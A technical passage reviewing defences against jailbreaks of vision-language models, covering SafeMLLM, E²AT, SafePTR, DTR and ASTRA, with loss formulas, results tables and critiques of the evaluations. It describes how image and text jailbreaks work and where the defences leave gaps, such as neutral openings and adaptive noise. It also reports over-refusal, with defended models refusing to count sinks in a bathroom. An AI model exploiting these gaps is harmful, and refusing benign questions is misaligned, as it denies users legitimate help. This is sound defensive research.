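SafeDecoding adjusts only the first two tokens, on the assumption that they determine what kind of answer follows. This is often true of text models, but a VLM can also begin by describing the image, since users often ask it about pictures. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the undefended LLaVA lists the objects in an image before starting on the instructions. An opening such as "The image shows" neither accepts nor refuses the request, so an expert trained to refuse might not make it much less likely, and SafeDecoding stops adjusting before the harmful part begins.

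The invented example for CoCA shows how much this can matter. Suppose the model goes on to write something harmful 90% of the time after "Sure", 1% after "I" and 50% after "The". The chance of a harmful answer is about 0.76 before any adjustment. Adjusting the first token lowers it to about 0.085, of which the neutral opening "The" accounts for 0.036, nearly as much as "Sure". If an attack raises the score of "The" to 6.0 both with and without the principle, CoCA has no difference to amplify for that token. "The" then keeps a probability of 0.81 after the adjustment, and the chance of a harmful answer is about 0.4.

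CoCA could still prevent a harmful answer after the opening, since it adjusts every token and the safety principle may begin to have an effect once the answer reaches the harmful part. This doesn't seem to be enough in practice, at least for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which do not rely on an affirmative opening, still succeeded.

Unlearning depends less on the answer's opening because its loss covers the whole harmful answer. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example in which the unlearned model starts as if to comply but says in the same sentence that it cannot assist. They argue that a model given ordinary fine-tuning on refusals cannot do this, because once a few harmful tokens are in the answer, it treats them as context to continue. Their evidence is a handful of examples and the better ASR figures. They do not force harmful openings of different lengths,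 which would test the claim directly.

Unlearning has a different gap, because a harmful answer can take countless forms and training makes only the sampled ones less likely. The probability removed from one wording could move to another wording of the same instructions. The refusal term in the loss is meant to prevent this, but whether it works for an unfamiliar request depends on how well the training examples cover that kind of harm.

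SafetyReminder comes closest to addressing the problem directly, since its training examples break off at random points and its checks continue throughout the answer. However, it depends on its classifier detecting the harm. On LLaVA, the highest remaining ASR was 12.7%, on MM-SafetyBench. The ASR on FigStep was only 2.6%, although both benchmarks put the harmful content in images, so hiding harmful content in an image is not enough by itself to defeat the checks.

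## Adversarial training against affirmative openings

Unlearning trains a model on harmful answers that a developer collected in advance. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training, updates it to resist that attack, and attacks the updated model again. Much of the earlier work on this approach concerned classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, so an attack succeeds if it changes the label. A VLM writes free text, so the developer must decide which text the attacks should make more likely and which text the model should write instead.

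In SafeMLLM, Yin and colleagues pair each harmful request with an affirmative opening $c$, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", and a refusal $r$. Each round of training has an attack step, which searches for an input that makes $c$ more likely than $r$, and a defence step, which changes the model so that $r$ becomes more likely than $c$ on that input.

### Attacking the model without an image

A strong attack on a VLM might combine an adversarial image with an adversarial text string. Generating both in every round would be slow, because each change to the image has to pass through the image encoder and finding the text requires searching a large vocabulary.

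SafeMLLM attacks the model with vectors in the language model's token embedding space instead of an image or text. It places eight vectors before the request and eight after it. In all the VLMs that Yin and colleagues studied, the image comes before the text, so the first eight vectors stand in for an adversarial image, and the last eight stand in for a suffix like the one GCG adds. Both sets start as the embeddings of ordinary words, and the attack step adjusts them by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

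Let $p(c)$ and $p(r)$ be the probabilities of the two replies, given the request and the vectors around it. For one request, the attack step minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log p(c) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(c) - \log p(r)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. The first term, called the target loss, is small when the affirmative opening is likely. The second, the contrastive loss, is small when the affirmative opening is much more likely than the refusal.

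SafeDecoding is based on the observation that a refusal often remains a likely opening even after a successful jailbreak. An attack that only raised $p(c)$ might therefore still end in a refusal, so Yin and colleagues added the contrastive loss. They decided against simply minimising $p(r)$, which they say can push the model into writing nonsense.

The vectors are a stronger attack than real inputs in one way, because they can take values that no word or picture would produce. The model therefore learns to resist a wider range of inputs than an attacker could send. They are weaker in another, because only eight of them precede the request, whereas a real image in LLaVA-13B takes up 576 tokens.

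To check whether this shortcut weakened the defence, Yin and colleagues trained LLaVA in two other ways. One optimised a real image in every round. The other extended latent adversarial training, a method from text models, which perturbs internal representations at several layers. They then attacked each trained model with ImgJP.

| Perturbation used in training | Seconds per round, LLaVA-7B | ASR (%) | Seconds per round, LLaVA-13B | ASR (%) |
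|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 84 | 5 | 264 | 0 |
| Internal representations | 56 | 10 | 192 | 3 |
| SafeMLLM's vectors | 21 | 6 | 39 | 0 |

Optimising a real image gave almost the same protection but took four to seven times as long. For LLaVA-13B, the 250 rounds that SafeMLLM uses take about 18 hours with a real image and less than 3 hours without one.

### Making the refusal more likely

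In the defence step, the vectors stay fixed and the model changes. The loss has the same form as before, with the two replies swapped:

$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log p(r) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(r) - \log p(c)\big)$$

The contrastive term becomes easier to read once the sigmoid function is written out:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\log p(r) - \log p(c)\big) = -\log \frac{1}{1 + p(c)/p(r)} = -\log \frac{p(r)}{p(r)+p(c)}$$

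If the model could give only these two replies, the fraction would be the probability that it chose the refusal. Suppose $p(r) = 0.02$ and $p(c) = 0.08$. The fraction is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and the contrastive loss is −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61. The table compares this with two other cases. All the probabilities are invented, and those of real replies are usually far smaller because each is the product of many token probabilities.

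| $p(r)$ | $p(c)$ | Target loss | Contrastive loss | Total with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.91 | 1.61 | 4.07 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.53 | 0.22 | 2.55 |
| 0.000002 | 0.0000005 | 13.12 | 0.22 | 13.14 |

In the last row, the model is very unlikely to give either reply and will probably write something else. The contrastive loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it is as low here as in the row above, and the target loss is needed to rule this case out.

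The same thing happened in practice when Yin and colleagues trained models with the contrastive loss alone. Both $p(r)$ and $p(c)$ became very low, and the models often replied to the training requests with strings of meaningless word fragments. With the target loss included, the models wrote coherent refusals.

The target loss also has a weakness, because it has no term for $c$. Raising $p(r)$ tends to lower the probability of other replies, but only the contrastive loss specifically pushes down the probability of the affirmative opening. That push is proportional to $p(c)/(p(r)+p(c))$, which is 0.8 in the first row of the table and 0.2 in the second, so it weakens once the refusal is much more likely than the affirmative opening.

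A model trained only on these losses could learn to refuse everything. SafeMLLM therefore adds a utility loss, which is the ordinary training loss on harmless questions about images:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\log p(y \mid I, q)$$

Here $I$ is an image, $q$ is a question about it, and $y$ is the correct answer. Each update minimises the sum of the defence and utility losses.

Yin and colleagues used only 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless image-question pairs from LLaVA's instruction data. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the affirmative openings and the refusals, and told it to vary the wording so that the trained model would not simply learn one phrase. Training changes the connector and the language model through LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The image encoder stays unchanged. Training takes about four hours on one A100 data-centre graphics processor.

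### Attacks on the defended models

Yin and colleagues published SafeMLLM at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. In the February 2025 version of their paper, they tested the 7B and 13B versions (roughly 7 and 13 billion parameters) of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. They attacked each model with ImgJP, VAA, GCG, AutoDAN, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench.

ImgJP, VAA and GCG were run after the defence had been trained and used the defended model's gradients, so the attacker had full access to everything that training had changed. ImgJP and VAA could also alter the image by any amount, even if a person would notice. This is a much harder test than using ready-made attacks, as most of the experiments on unlearning and decoding did.

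The comparison includes three other trained defences. VLGuard, the safety fine-tuning method, generates no attacks during training, and its developers had released only LLaVA models. R2D2, from *HarmBench* (2024), and CAT, from *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), are adversarial training methods for text models. R2D2 builds its attacks from real tokens, as GCG does, while CAT perturbs the embeddings, which can change by tiny amounts in any direction. Yin and colleagues applied R2D2 and CAT to each VLM's language model on its own, then reconnected it to the image encoder and connector.

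The average ASR over the six models, in per cent, was:

| Attack | Undefended | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| VAA | 35.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GCG | 59.0 | 23.2 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 81.2 | 41.3 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| FigStep | 35.0 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.5 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 0.1 |

SafeMLLM did best against every attack. Its worst single result was 6%, for ImgJP on LLaVA-7B.

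The zero success rates are less precise than they look. For ImgJP, Yin and colleagues made one adversarial image per model from 25 questions and tried it on 100 others. GCG likewise produced one suffix per model, so its 600 answers test only six suffixes, and an attacker who tried again from a different starting point might find a better one. AutoDAN provides stronger evidence because it searches for a new prompt for every question, and one of its 600 searches succeeded.

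VLGuard did well against FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, with an average ASR on LLaVA of 1% or less. Against ImgJP, the average ASR with VLGuard was 62%, hardly better than the 67% for undefended models, and on LLaVA-7B VLGuard raised the ASR from 75% to 88%. But it reduced VAA's average ASR from 48.8% to 8.8%, and GCG's ASR on LLaVA-13B from 64% to 26%, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that VLGuard cannot defend against white-box attacks is a little too strong.

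CAT protected LLaVA impressively well against ImgJP for a method that trains without images. The attack succeeded 6.5% of the time on average, compared with 3% against SafeMLLM and 44% against R2D2. This fits the textual unlearning results, in which training on text also protected against image attacks. It also suggests that perturbing embeddings prepares a model for adversarial images better than searching through real tokens does, although CAT and R2D2 may differ in other ways that affect the result. However, CAT's protection was uneven. ImgJP still succeeded half the time on MiniGPT-4 13B, and FigStep succeeded 17% of the time on LLaVA.

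The comparison slightly favours SafeMLLM because it trained the connector and the language model together on data that included images, whereas R2D2 and CAT changed only the language model. Yin and colleagues present R2D2 and CAT as the obvious way to apply existing methods to VLMs, and the comparison is fair for that purpose. It does not show how well CAT would do if it were adapted to images as carefully.

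### Which parts of SafeMLLM matter

Yin and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and attacked the 13B models with ImgJP again. The ASR in per cent was:

| Version | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 23 | 18 | 0 |
| Without the target loss | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Without the vectors before the request | 5 | 23 | 1 |
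| Without the vectors after the request | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the contrastive loss weakened the defense most on average, even though its weight in the total loss is only 0.1. The experiment removed it from both steps, so the effect could come from weaker attacks during training, a weaker update to the model, or both. The weight made little difference once it was large enough. On MiniGPT-4 13B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 changed the ASR by only two percentage points.

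The vectors after the request are meant to prepare the model for text suffixes, but the experiment did not include GCG, a text-suffix attack. They look almost unnecessary against ImgJP, which attacks through the image that comes before the request.

None of the removals made much difference on LLaVA. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that its language model, Vicuna 1.5, had already received. That can only be part of the explanation, since ImgJP succeeded 59% of the time on the undefended LLaVA-13B. Existing safety training seems to make adversarial training much easier, so that even a reduced version is enough.

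Adding vectors also improved protection only up to a point. In tests with 2, 8, 32 and 64 vectors on each side, protection got worse at 64. Yin and colleagues think too many vectors make training harder.

### The cost to harmless requests

GPT-4 Turbo rated the 13B models' answers to 100 harmless questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Removing the utility loss from the full method lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 6.81 to 2.10 and InstructBLIP's from 7.34 to 1.97. LLaVA's score barely changed, from 7.45 to 7.29.

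The low scores came from over-refusal. When asked how many sinks were in a bathroom, one model trained without the utility loss replied that it had to prioritise safety and could not provide that information. It also refused to answer why a street might be named after the singer Mel Tormé.

With the utility loss, the total score on MM-Vet rose for five of the six models and fell by 0.7 points for InstructBLIP-7B. Some of the gains are surprisingly large for a safety method. InstructBLIP-13B's total rose from 27.8 to 31.3 and its score for written answers from 10.4 to 26.1, probably because the utility loss trained it on LLaVA's instruction data, which contains full written answers. Gains from this training could hide some damage done by the defence.

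The more detailed scores show signs of such damage. InstructBLIP-7B's score for reading text in images fell from 22.6 to 13.5, and MiniGPT-4 13B's fell from 14.2 to 9.3. LLaVA's scores did not fall. The two drops contradict Yin and colleagues' claim that SafeMLLM maintains quality across all aspects, though MM-Vet has only 217 questions and its scores for individual skills are noisy.

The ability to read text in images matters because FigStep hides harmful words in pictures. A model could resist FigStep by reading the words and recognising the request as harmful, or by becoming less willing or able to answer any question written in a picture. Showing the model harmless questions in FigStep's format would be a simple way to distinguish the two, but Yin and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not measure refusals of harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

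### E²AT: attacking the image and the text together

Yin and colleagues describe SafeMLLM as the first use of adversarial training against jailbreaks on VLMs. The paper on E²AT (Efficient End-to-end Adversarial Training), first released as ProEAT, makes a similar claim for its own method. Neither paper's experiments include the other's defence.

E²AT trains against altered images and real text suffixes instead of free-standing vectors. Like SafeMLLM, it trains the connector and the language model and leaves the image encoder unchanged. One component works on the connector, here called the projector. It searches for a small change to an image $x$ that moves the projector's output $F_p$ as far as possible, and then trains the projector to reduce that movement:

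$$L_{\text{projector}} = \|F_p(x_{\text{adv}}) - F_p(x)\|^2$$

If this loss were zero, the language model would receive the same vectors for the clean and altered images, so the alteration could not affect its answer. But a projector that gives the same output for every image would also make the loss zero, so training has to reward correct answers about clean images as well.

In joint training, E²AT alters the image to make a harmful target answer more likely and adds a suffix in the style of GCG. It then updates the model to refuse this combined attack while still answering ordinary questions. The two goals can conflict, and E²AT adjusts their weights as training goes on. It keeps a moving average of each loss,

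$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta) L_t$$

and gives each goal a weight equal to its share of the total:

$$W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{adv}}}, \qquad W_{\text{normal}} = 1 - W_{\text{adv}}$$

Suppose the average loss early in training is 3 on attacks and 1 on ordinary questions. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and most of the update goes towards resisting attacks. If the attack loss later falls to 0.5 while the loss on ordinary questions stays at 1, the weights become 0.33 and 0.67, and the update shifts towards ordinary questions. Limits on the weights keep both goals in the update. SafeMLLM, by contrast, weights its defence and utility losses equally throughout training.

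E²AT also has a term that compares the model's losses with those of a reference model,

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\big(W_{\text{normal}}(L_{\text{normal}} - L_{\text{normal}}^{\text{ref}}) + W_{\text{adv}}(L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{ref}})\big)$$

which its developers say keeps the model's behaviour close to the reference. It is hard to see how the formula does this. If the reference model is frozen, its losses are constants, and subtracting a constant does not change the gradient. With the weights held fixed during each update, the whole term just multiplies the update by $1+\alpha$.

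The developers tested E²AT on JailBreakV-28K, which contains 20,000 text-based and 8,000 image-based attacks, and used a LLaVA-based model as the judge. The table shows percentages before and after training. The accuracy column comes from LLaVA-Bench, a set of harmless questions about images.

| Model | ASR, average of five attack types | ASR, FigStep only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2 → 5.4 | 36 → 18 | 54.5 → 57.7 |
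| Bunny-1.0-4B | 26.6 → 0.2 | 42 → 0 | 55.4 → 54.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 43.4 → 6.8 | 32 → 14 | 65.0 → 61.5 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate for LLaVA fell from 29% to 1%. These results can't be used to rank the method against SafeMLLM, because the judge and many of the questions differ, and papers report different scores even for the same baseline.

Bunny seems to lose almost no accuracy, but its accuracy and ASR figures appear to come from different points in training. After the first pass through the data, accuracy was 54.7% and FigStep still succeeded 17% of the time. FigStep's ASR reached the level in the table only after the second pass, when accuracy had dropped to 52.7%. Accuracy fell to 51.3% after a third pass. A loss of about three points is still modest.

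The choice of refusal text had a larger effect. Training LLaVA to give one fixed refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't", reduced FigStep's ASR to zero. Accuracy also fell to 50.5%, below that of the undefended model, because LLaVA gave the same reply to legitimate questions. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, accuracy rose to 57.7%, but FigStep's ASR was 18%. SafeMLLM also trains on varied refusals, and the E²AT result is a good reason to do so, at least where usefulness matters.

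E²AT's other experiments offer some support for the idea that image-like perturbations are especially useful in training. E²AT trained Bunny for one pass with each kind of attack on its own. With text suffixes alone, the average ASR was 27%, the same as with no defence. With altered images alone, it was 7%, and most of that protection was against text-based attacks. However, the suffixes came from a very short search, so they may have been too weak to teach the model much.

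Small differences between versions of E²AT are weak evidence that one version is better than another. The E²AT paper reports FigStep ASRs of 18%, 7% and 4% for LLaVA in three separate comparisons, each time with an accuracy of 57.7% and apparently the same settings, and does not explain the variation. The drops in ASR from the undefended models are much larger than this variation, but many of the gaps between training recipes are not.

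### When the test resembles the training

SafeMLLM's attack step makes an affirmative opening more likely, which is also what ImgJP and GCG do with real images and real text. The defended model has therefore been trained against the goal of these attacks, if not their exact form. E²AT's training is even closer to its test, because it uses GCG in both. E²AT reports an evaluation against "adaptive" attacks, in which GCG's ASR on LLaVA fell from 98% to 8%, AutoDAN's from 100% to 8% and BAP's from 68% to 2%. The evaluation assumes an attacker who is fully aware of the defence, but the attacks it names are standard ones.

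Such tests are still worth running. Many defences would fail them, as VLGuard did against ImgJP, and a defence that cannot stop the attack it trained on is unlikely to stop a harder one. Passing also takes more than memorising the training attacks. SafeMLLM was trained on eight vectors placed in front of a request, yet it resisted images that fill 576 token positions and were made specifically for the defended model. BAP alters the image and the prompt together, which SafeMLLM's tests do not.

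A low ASR can mean that no effective attack exists or only that the search did not find one. Adversarial training sometimes makes a model's gradients uninformative without removing its weaknesses, which researchers call gradient masking. Attacks that follow those gradients then fail, even though a different kind of search would succeed. SafeMLLM's results are some evidence against gradient masking, because AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm, and FigStep, which uses no gradients, both did about as badly as ImgJP. But Yin and colleagues kept the settings from each attack's original paper, which were chosen for models without this defence. Longer searches and repeated attempts would show whether the defended models are resistant or only take longer to break.

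Of the six attacks, VAA best tests whether the protection extends to other goals, because it does not aim for an affirmative opening. SafeMLLM cut its average ASR from 35.8% to 0.4%, which is one harmful answer in 240. The target loss may explain this, since making a refusal very likely makes every other reply less likely, including harmful ones that open with neither $c$ nor $r$. But VAA was already a fairly weak attack, and CAT had already reduced its ASR to 4.6%. An attacker could also choose a goal with SafeMLLM in mind, such as a harmful answer that begins like a refusal.

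It is also unclear whether SafeMLLM makes harmful content less likely once a reply has begun affirmatively. The affirmative replies in its training stop before any harmful content, as they do in most attacks that use them, so the loss does not directly penalize that content. SafeMLLM could therefore have left safety alignment shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, with an opening that is very hard to elicit but a harmful continuation that is as likely as before once the opening is in place. Supplying the defended models with harmful openings of different lengths would settle this with little effort, but neither Yin and colleagues nor the E²AT paper reports such a test.

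## Finding and weakening the input tokens that trigger harmful answers

Some defences find the part of the input that carries an attack and weaken it while the model is running. Unlearning and adversarial training, by contrast, change how the model responds to an attack, whichever part of the input carries it. Defences that weaken the input don't change the model's weights, so a developer can add them to an existing VLM without further training.

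These methods assume that a jailbreak depends mostly on a few input tokens, often visual ones. If so, a defence could weaken those tokens and leave the rest of the image for the model to use. The assumption is easy to believe for FigStep, where only the patches with words on them contain the request, but less obvious for optimised noise, which covers the whole image.

### SafePTR: removing tokens that lie far from a safety instruction

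In *SafePTR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for these tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B and DeepSeek-VL2, using attacks from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's hidden state with information from other tokens. The researchers removed the hidden states of the input that carried the attack, either the image or the text, from two or four neighbouring layers at a time. This cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 4.2% in the most sensitive layers, which were layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 and layers 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2. Removing them from later layers helped much less.

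That experiment shows where in the model an attack takes effect, but it removes the whole image or the whole text at once. To pick out individual tokens, Chen and colleagues compared each token's hidden state $V$ with the hidden state $R$ of an instruction to answer safely:

$$S = 1 - \cos(V, R)$$

The cosine distance $S$ is 0 if two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Chen and colleagues counted a token as harmful if its distance exceeded a threshold. By this definition, fewer than 1% of tokens were harmful in LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, and between 1.25% and 1.66% in DeepSeek-VL2. For LLaVA, that is about four tokens per image. In one violent image, the tokens with large distances covered armed figures and smoke, but also some patches of plain background.

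Distance from a safety instruction is only a rough sign of harm. Chen and colleagues found that, on average, inputs that led to unsafe answers were further from the instruction than inputs that led to safe ones. The gap between the centres of the two groups was 0.11 to 0.14 in three comparisons, but only 0.02 for MiniGPT-4 on FigStep.

SafePTR adds the safety instruction to the model's input and, in the two vulnerable layers, removes the 10% of tokens furthest from that instruction. It ranks image and text tokens separately because they naturally lie at different distances from the instruction. A parallel computation runs the same layers with nothing removed, and SafePTR uses its results to put the missing tokens back so that later layers have the full set. The restored positions include every token that SafePTR removed, although Chen and colleagues call this step restoring benign features.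 The protection therefore depends on later layers not picking up the harmful content again.

The table shows the average ASR in per cent without and with SafePTR.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 1.2 | 51.7 → 0.9 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 53.4 → 3.6 | 44.7 → 8.0 | 58.3 → 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 54.4 → 0.4 | 59.4 → 3.5 | 72.7 → 2.4 |

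JailBreakV-28K is the best test of the three because Chen and colleagues used the other two, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, to choose the layers where SafePTR removes tokens and the share it removes. SafePTR did about as well on JailBreakV-28K as on the other two.

The experiment on how many tokens to remove is harder to reconcile with the premise. These are the results for LLaVA:

| Tokens removed | FigStep ASR (%) | MM-SafetyBench ASR (%) | MM-Vet score |
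|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 52.3 | 30.3 |
| 2.5% | 39.4 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 3.3 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 32.3 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.1 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

If fewer than 1% of tokens caused the jailbreaks, removing the most distant 2.5% should have stopped most of them, but it stopped only about a fifth. Either the distance ranks the tokens poorly, or the harmful content is spread over more of them than the threshold suggests. The table also makes it less likely that the added safety instruction alone stops the attacks, because most still succeeded when the instruction was present and SafePTR removed 2.5% of tokens.

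SafePTR also removes 10% of the tokens from harmless inputs, which lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 30.3 to 24.5 when the tokens were not restored. With restoration, the score was 32.3, and the other two models also did slightly better than without the defence. DeepSeek-VL2's score for reading text in images still fell from 56.7 to 49.9. On LLaVA, SafePTR increased the time per answer by only 4%, from 3.52 to 3.67 seconds.

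None of these tests measured refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. All three attack sets existed before SafePTR, and the main experiments include no attack designed against it.

### Dynamic Token Reweighting: turning visual tokens down

SafePTR removes a fixed share of tokens from every input. DTR, introduced in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), instead gives each visual token a weight between 0 and 1 and recalculates the weights for every request. It applies them in the key-value cache, where the model stores its computations for the tokens it has already processed.

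To choose the weights, DTR needs a measure of how harmful a request looks to the model. Researchers working on text models have found that harmful and harmless requests tend to differ along one direction in a model's hidden states. Jiang and colleagues estimate this refusal direction by averaging the hidden state at the last token over 32 harmless text prompts, doing the same for 32 harmful ones, and subtracting:

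$$d = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

The model treats an input as more harmless the further its hidden state lies along $d$. Adding an image to a harmful request can move the hidden state in that direction, so that the model no longer identifies the request as one to refuse.

One could measure this push by replacing the image with a written description and comparing the two hidden states. But captioning takes time and can leave out the very details that make an attack work. Jiang and colleagues instead measure how far the request can move back towards the harmful side when they turn down its visual tokens. Let $f(x)$ be the hidden state for the original request and $f(x(\alpha))$ the hidden state when the visual tokens have weights $\alpha$. The largest possible movement is

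$$\Delta^*(x) = \max_{\alpha} \frac{\big(f(x) - f(x(\alpha))\big) \cdot d}{\|d\|}$$

This is called the reversal safety-relevant shift. The hypothesis is that jailbreaks have a large shift because turning down the attacker's disguise reveals a harmful request, while an ordinary request has no disguise to remove. In a comparison of 100 jailbreaks with 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet, the jailbreaks shifted much further, and the gap grew with each optimisation step.

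DTR does not sort requests into jailbreaks and ordinary questions. It runs the same optimisation on all of them, minimising

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{f(x(\alpha)) \cdot d}{\|d\|} + \lambda\,\|f(x) - f(x(\alpha))\|$$

The first term moves the request towards the harmful side, and the second penalises any change to the hidden state, with $\lambda = 0.1$. Suppose a jailbreak and an ordinary question both start at 2.0 along the refusal direction, and the best change in weights would move each hidden state by a distance of 3, adding 0.3 to the loss. The jailbreak would drop to 0.5 along that direction, reducing its loss from 2.0 to 0.8, so DTR changes the weights. The ordinary question would drop only to 1.8, raising its loss to 2.1, so DTR leaves its weights unchanged.

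DTR takes four optimisation steps and then discards the tokens with the lowest weights, about 20% of the total. It needs no curated safety images or training examples, but it does need the 64 text prompts, so Jiang and colleagues' claim that it needs no curated safety data is only partly true. The choice of prompts matters only a little. With prompts from other collections, the ASR on one attack ranged from 15.9% to 21.2%.

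Jiang and colleagues tested five VLMs and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the ASR in per cent for the attacks that combine the most elements. The HADES benchmark combines generated pictures, typed words and optimised noise.

| Model | HADES, all three elements | MM-SafetyBench, picture and words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 2, 7B | 56.9 → 15.9 | 74.5 → 10.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, 7B | 80.8 → 9.1 | 78.2 → 9.1 |
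| InternVL-2.5, 26B | 23.1 → 3.5 | 21.8 → 1.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.5 → 4.0 | 18.2 → 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout, 17B | 11.2 → 8.4 | not tested |

The gain was smallest on Llama 4 Scout, the newest of the five models, which already resisted most of the attacks. AdaShield, a defence that adds a warning to the prompt, came close to DTR on the two LLaVA models and beat it on a few attacks. But AdaShield damaged ordinary answers far more, reducing the recognition score on MM-Vet from 50.3 to 36.2, while DTR left it unchanged.

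DTR did more harm to other abilities of the same model, lowering its MM-Vet score for mathematics from 29.2 to 23.8 and its score for reading text from 33.4 to 30.6. Jiang and colleagues call these losses negligible, which understates the drop in mathematics. They also show that DTR lets a model describe a hand grenade when the user only asks what is in the picture. In another example, they mark DTR's description of a burning building as accurate even though it mentions a fire extinguisher, but they count the same detail as a hallucination when a simpler method produces it.

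They also overstate one of the safety results. They say that harmful answers to VLGuard's harmful questions with safe images fell from 66.5% to 7.4%, but those figures are the share of answers without a refusal phrase. By the GPT-4o judge's count, harmful answers fell only from 4.7% to 3.1%.

DTR increased the average time per answer from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds, or about 10%. Such timings depend heavily on the implementation. CoCA, which computes two sets of scores for every token, increased answer time by 17% in Jiang and colleagues' tests but about doubled it in Chen and colleagues' tests.

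Unlike the SafePTR experiments, the DTR tests include an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker took HADES images that already contained a generated picture and noise, then added more noise to make the reversal safety-relevant shift as small as possible. On 50 requests, the ASR was:

| | Original attack | Attack adapted to DTR |
|---|---|---|
| Without DTR | 32% | 68% |
| With DTR | 12% | 18% |

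Jiang and colleagues argue that DTR resists attacks because any push towards the harmless side that is large enough to get past the model's safety training is also large enough for DTR to detect and reverse. But the first row of the table doesn't fit this account. The adapted attack was designed to keep the reversible shift small, yet it worked more than twice as well as the original on the undefended model. An image can apparently push a request towards the harmless side in a way that is hard to undo by weakening tokens.

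The result with DTR is still encouraging, although the difference between 12% and 18% is only three answers. The added noise was aimed at DTR's measurement, not at getting a harmful answer from the defended model. Jiang and colleagues leave attacks that optimise for specific harmful tasks to future work.

### ASTRA: finding the tokens by masking them

SafePTR and DTR both assess tokens by where hidden states lie. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) uses a more direct test, hiding some of the visual tokens and checking whether the model becomes less likely to comply.

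Their method, ASTRA, does this once, before deployment, on 16 images that carry optimised noise. Let $g$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which visual tokens remain and which are masked. For each random mask, ASTRA records

$$f(g) = \log p(\text{"Sure, …"} \mid \text{masked image, harmful request})$$

Here is an invented case with four visual tokens.

| Visible tokens | Log-probability of "Sure" | Probability |
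|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.6 | 0.55 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | −4.2 | 0.015 |
| 2 and 4 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −4.6 | 0.01 |

Hiding token 2 makes "Sure" very unlikely, hiding token 4 makes a small difference, and tokens 1 and 3 have no effect. A linear model describes all five rows exactly:

$$f(g) = -4.6 + 4.0\,g_2 + 0.4\,g_4$$

Real images have far more tokens, and ASTRA tries only 96 masks at a time. LLaVA's 576 visual tokens would leave an ordinary linear fit with more unknowns than measurements. ASTRA therefore uses Lasso, which chooses the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

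$$\sum_n \Big(f(g_n) - b - \sum_j w_j g_{nj}\Big)^2 + \gamma \sum_j |w_j|$$

The second term penalises every weight, so tokens with little influence get a weight of exactly zero. In the example, a penalty that shrank each weight by 0.4 would leave only token 2, with a weight of 3.6. Using Lasso therefore builds in the premise that few tokens matter. The fit also assumes that the tokens' effects add up. If tokens 2 and 4 carried the same harmful content, hiding either one alone would change little, so the method could underestimate the influence of both.

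ASTRA next masks the 15 tokens with the largest weights and measures the change in the model's activation, which is its hidden state in one middle layer. It leaves the question empty so that the result does not depend on a particular request. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) with the whole image and (1, 4) with token 2 masked, the steering vector is the difference, $v = (2, 0)$. ASTRA averages these vectors over the 16 images.

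When the model later answers a user, ASTRA leaves the input tokens alone. It subtracts some of the steering vector from the activation $h$ of each new token in the answer:

$$h' = h - \alpha \max\!\big(\cos(h - h_0,\, v),\, 0\big)\,\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

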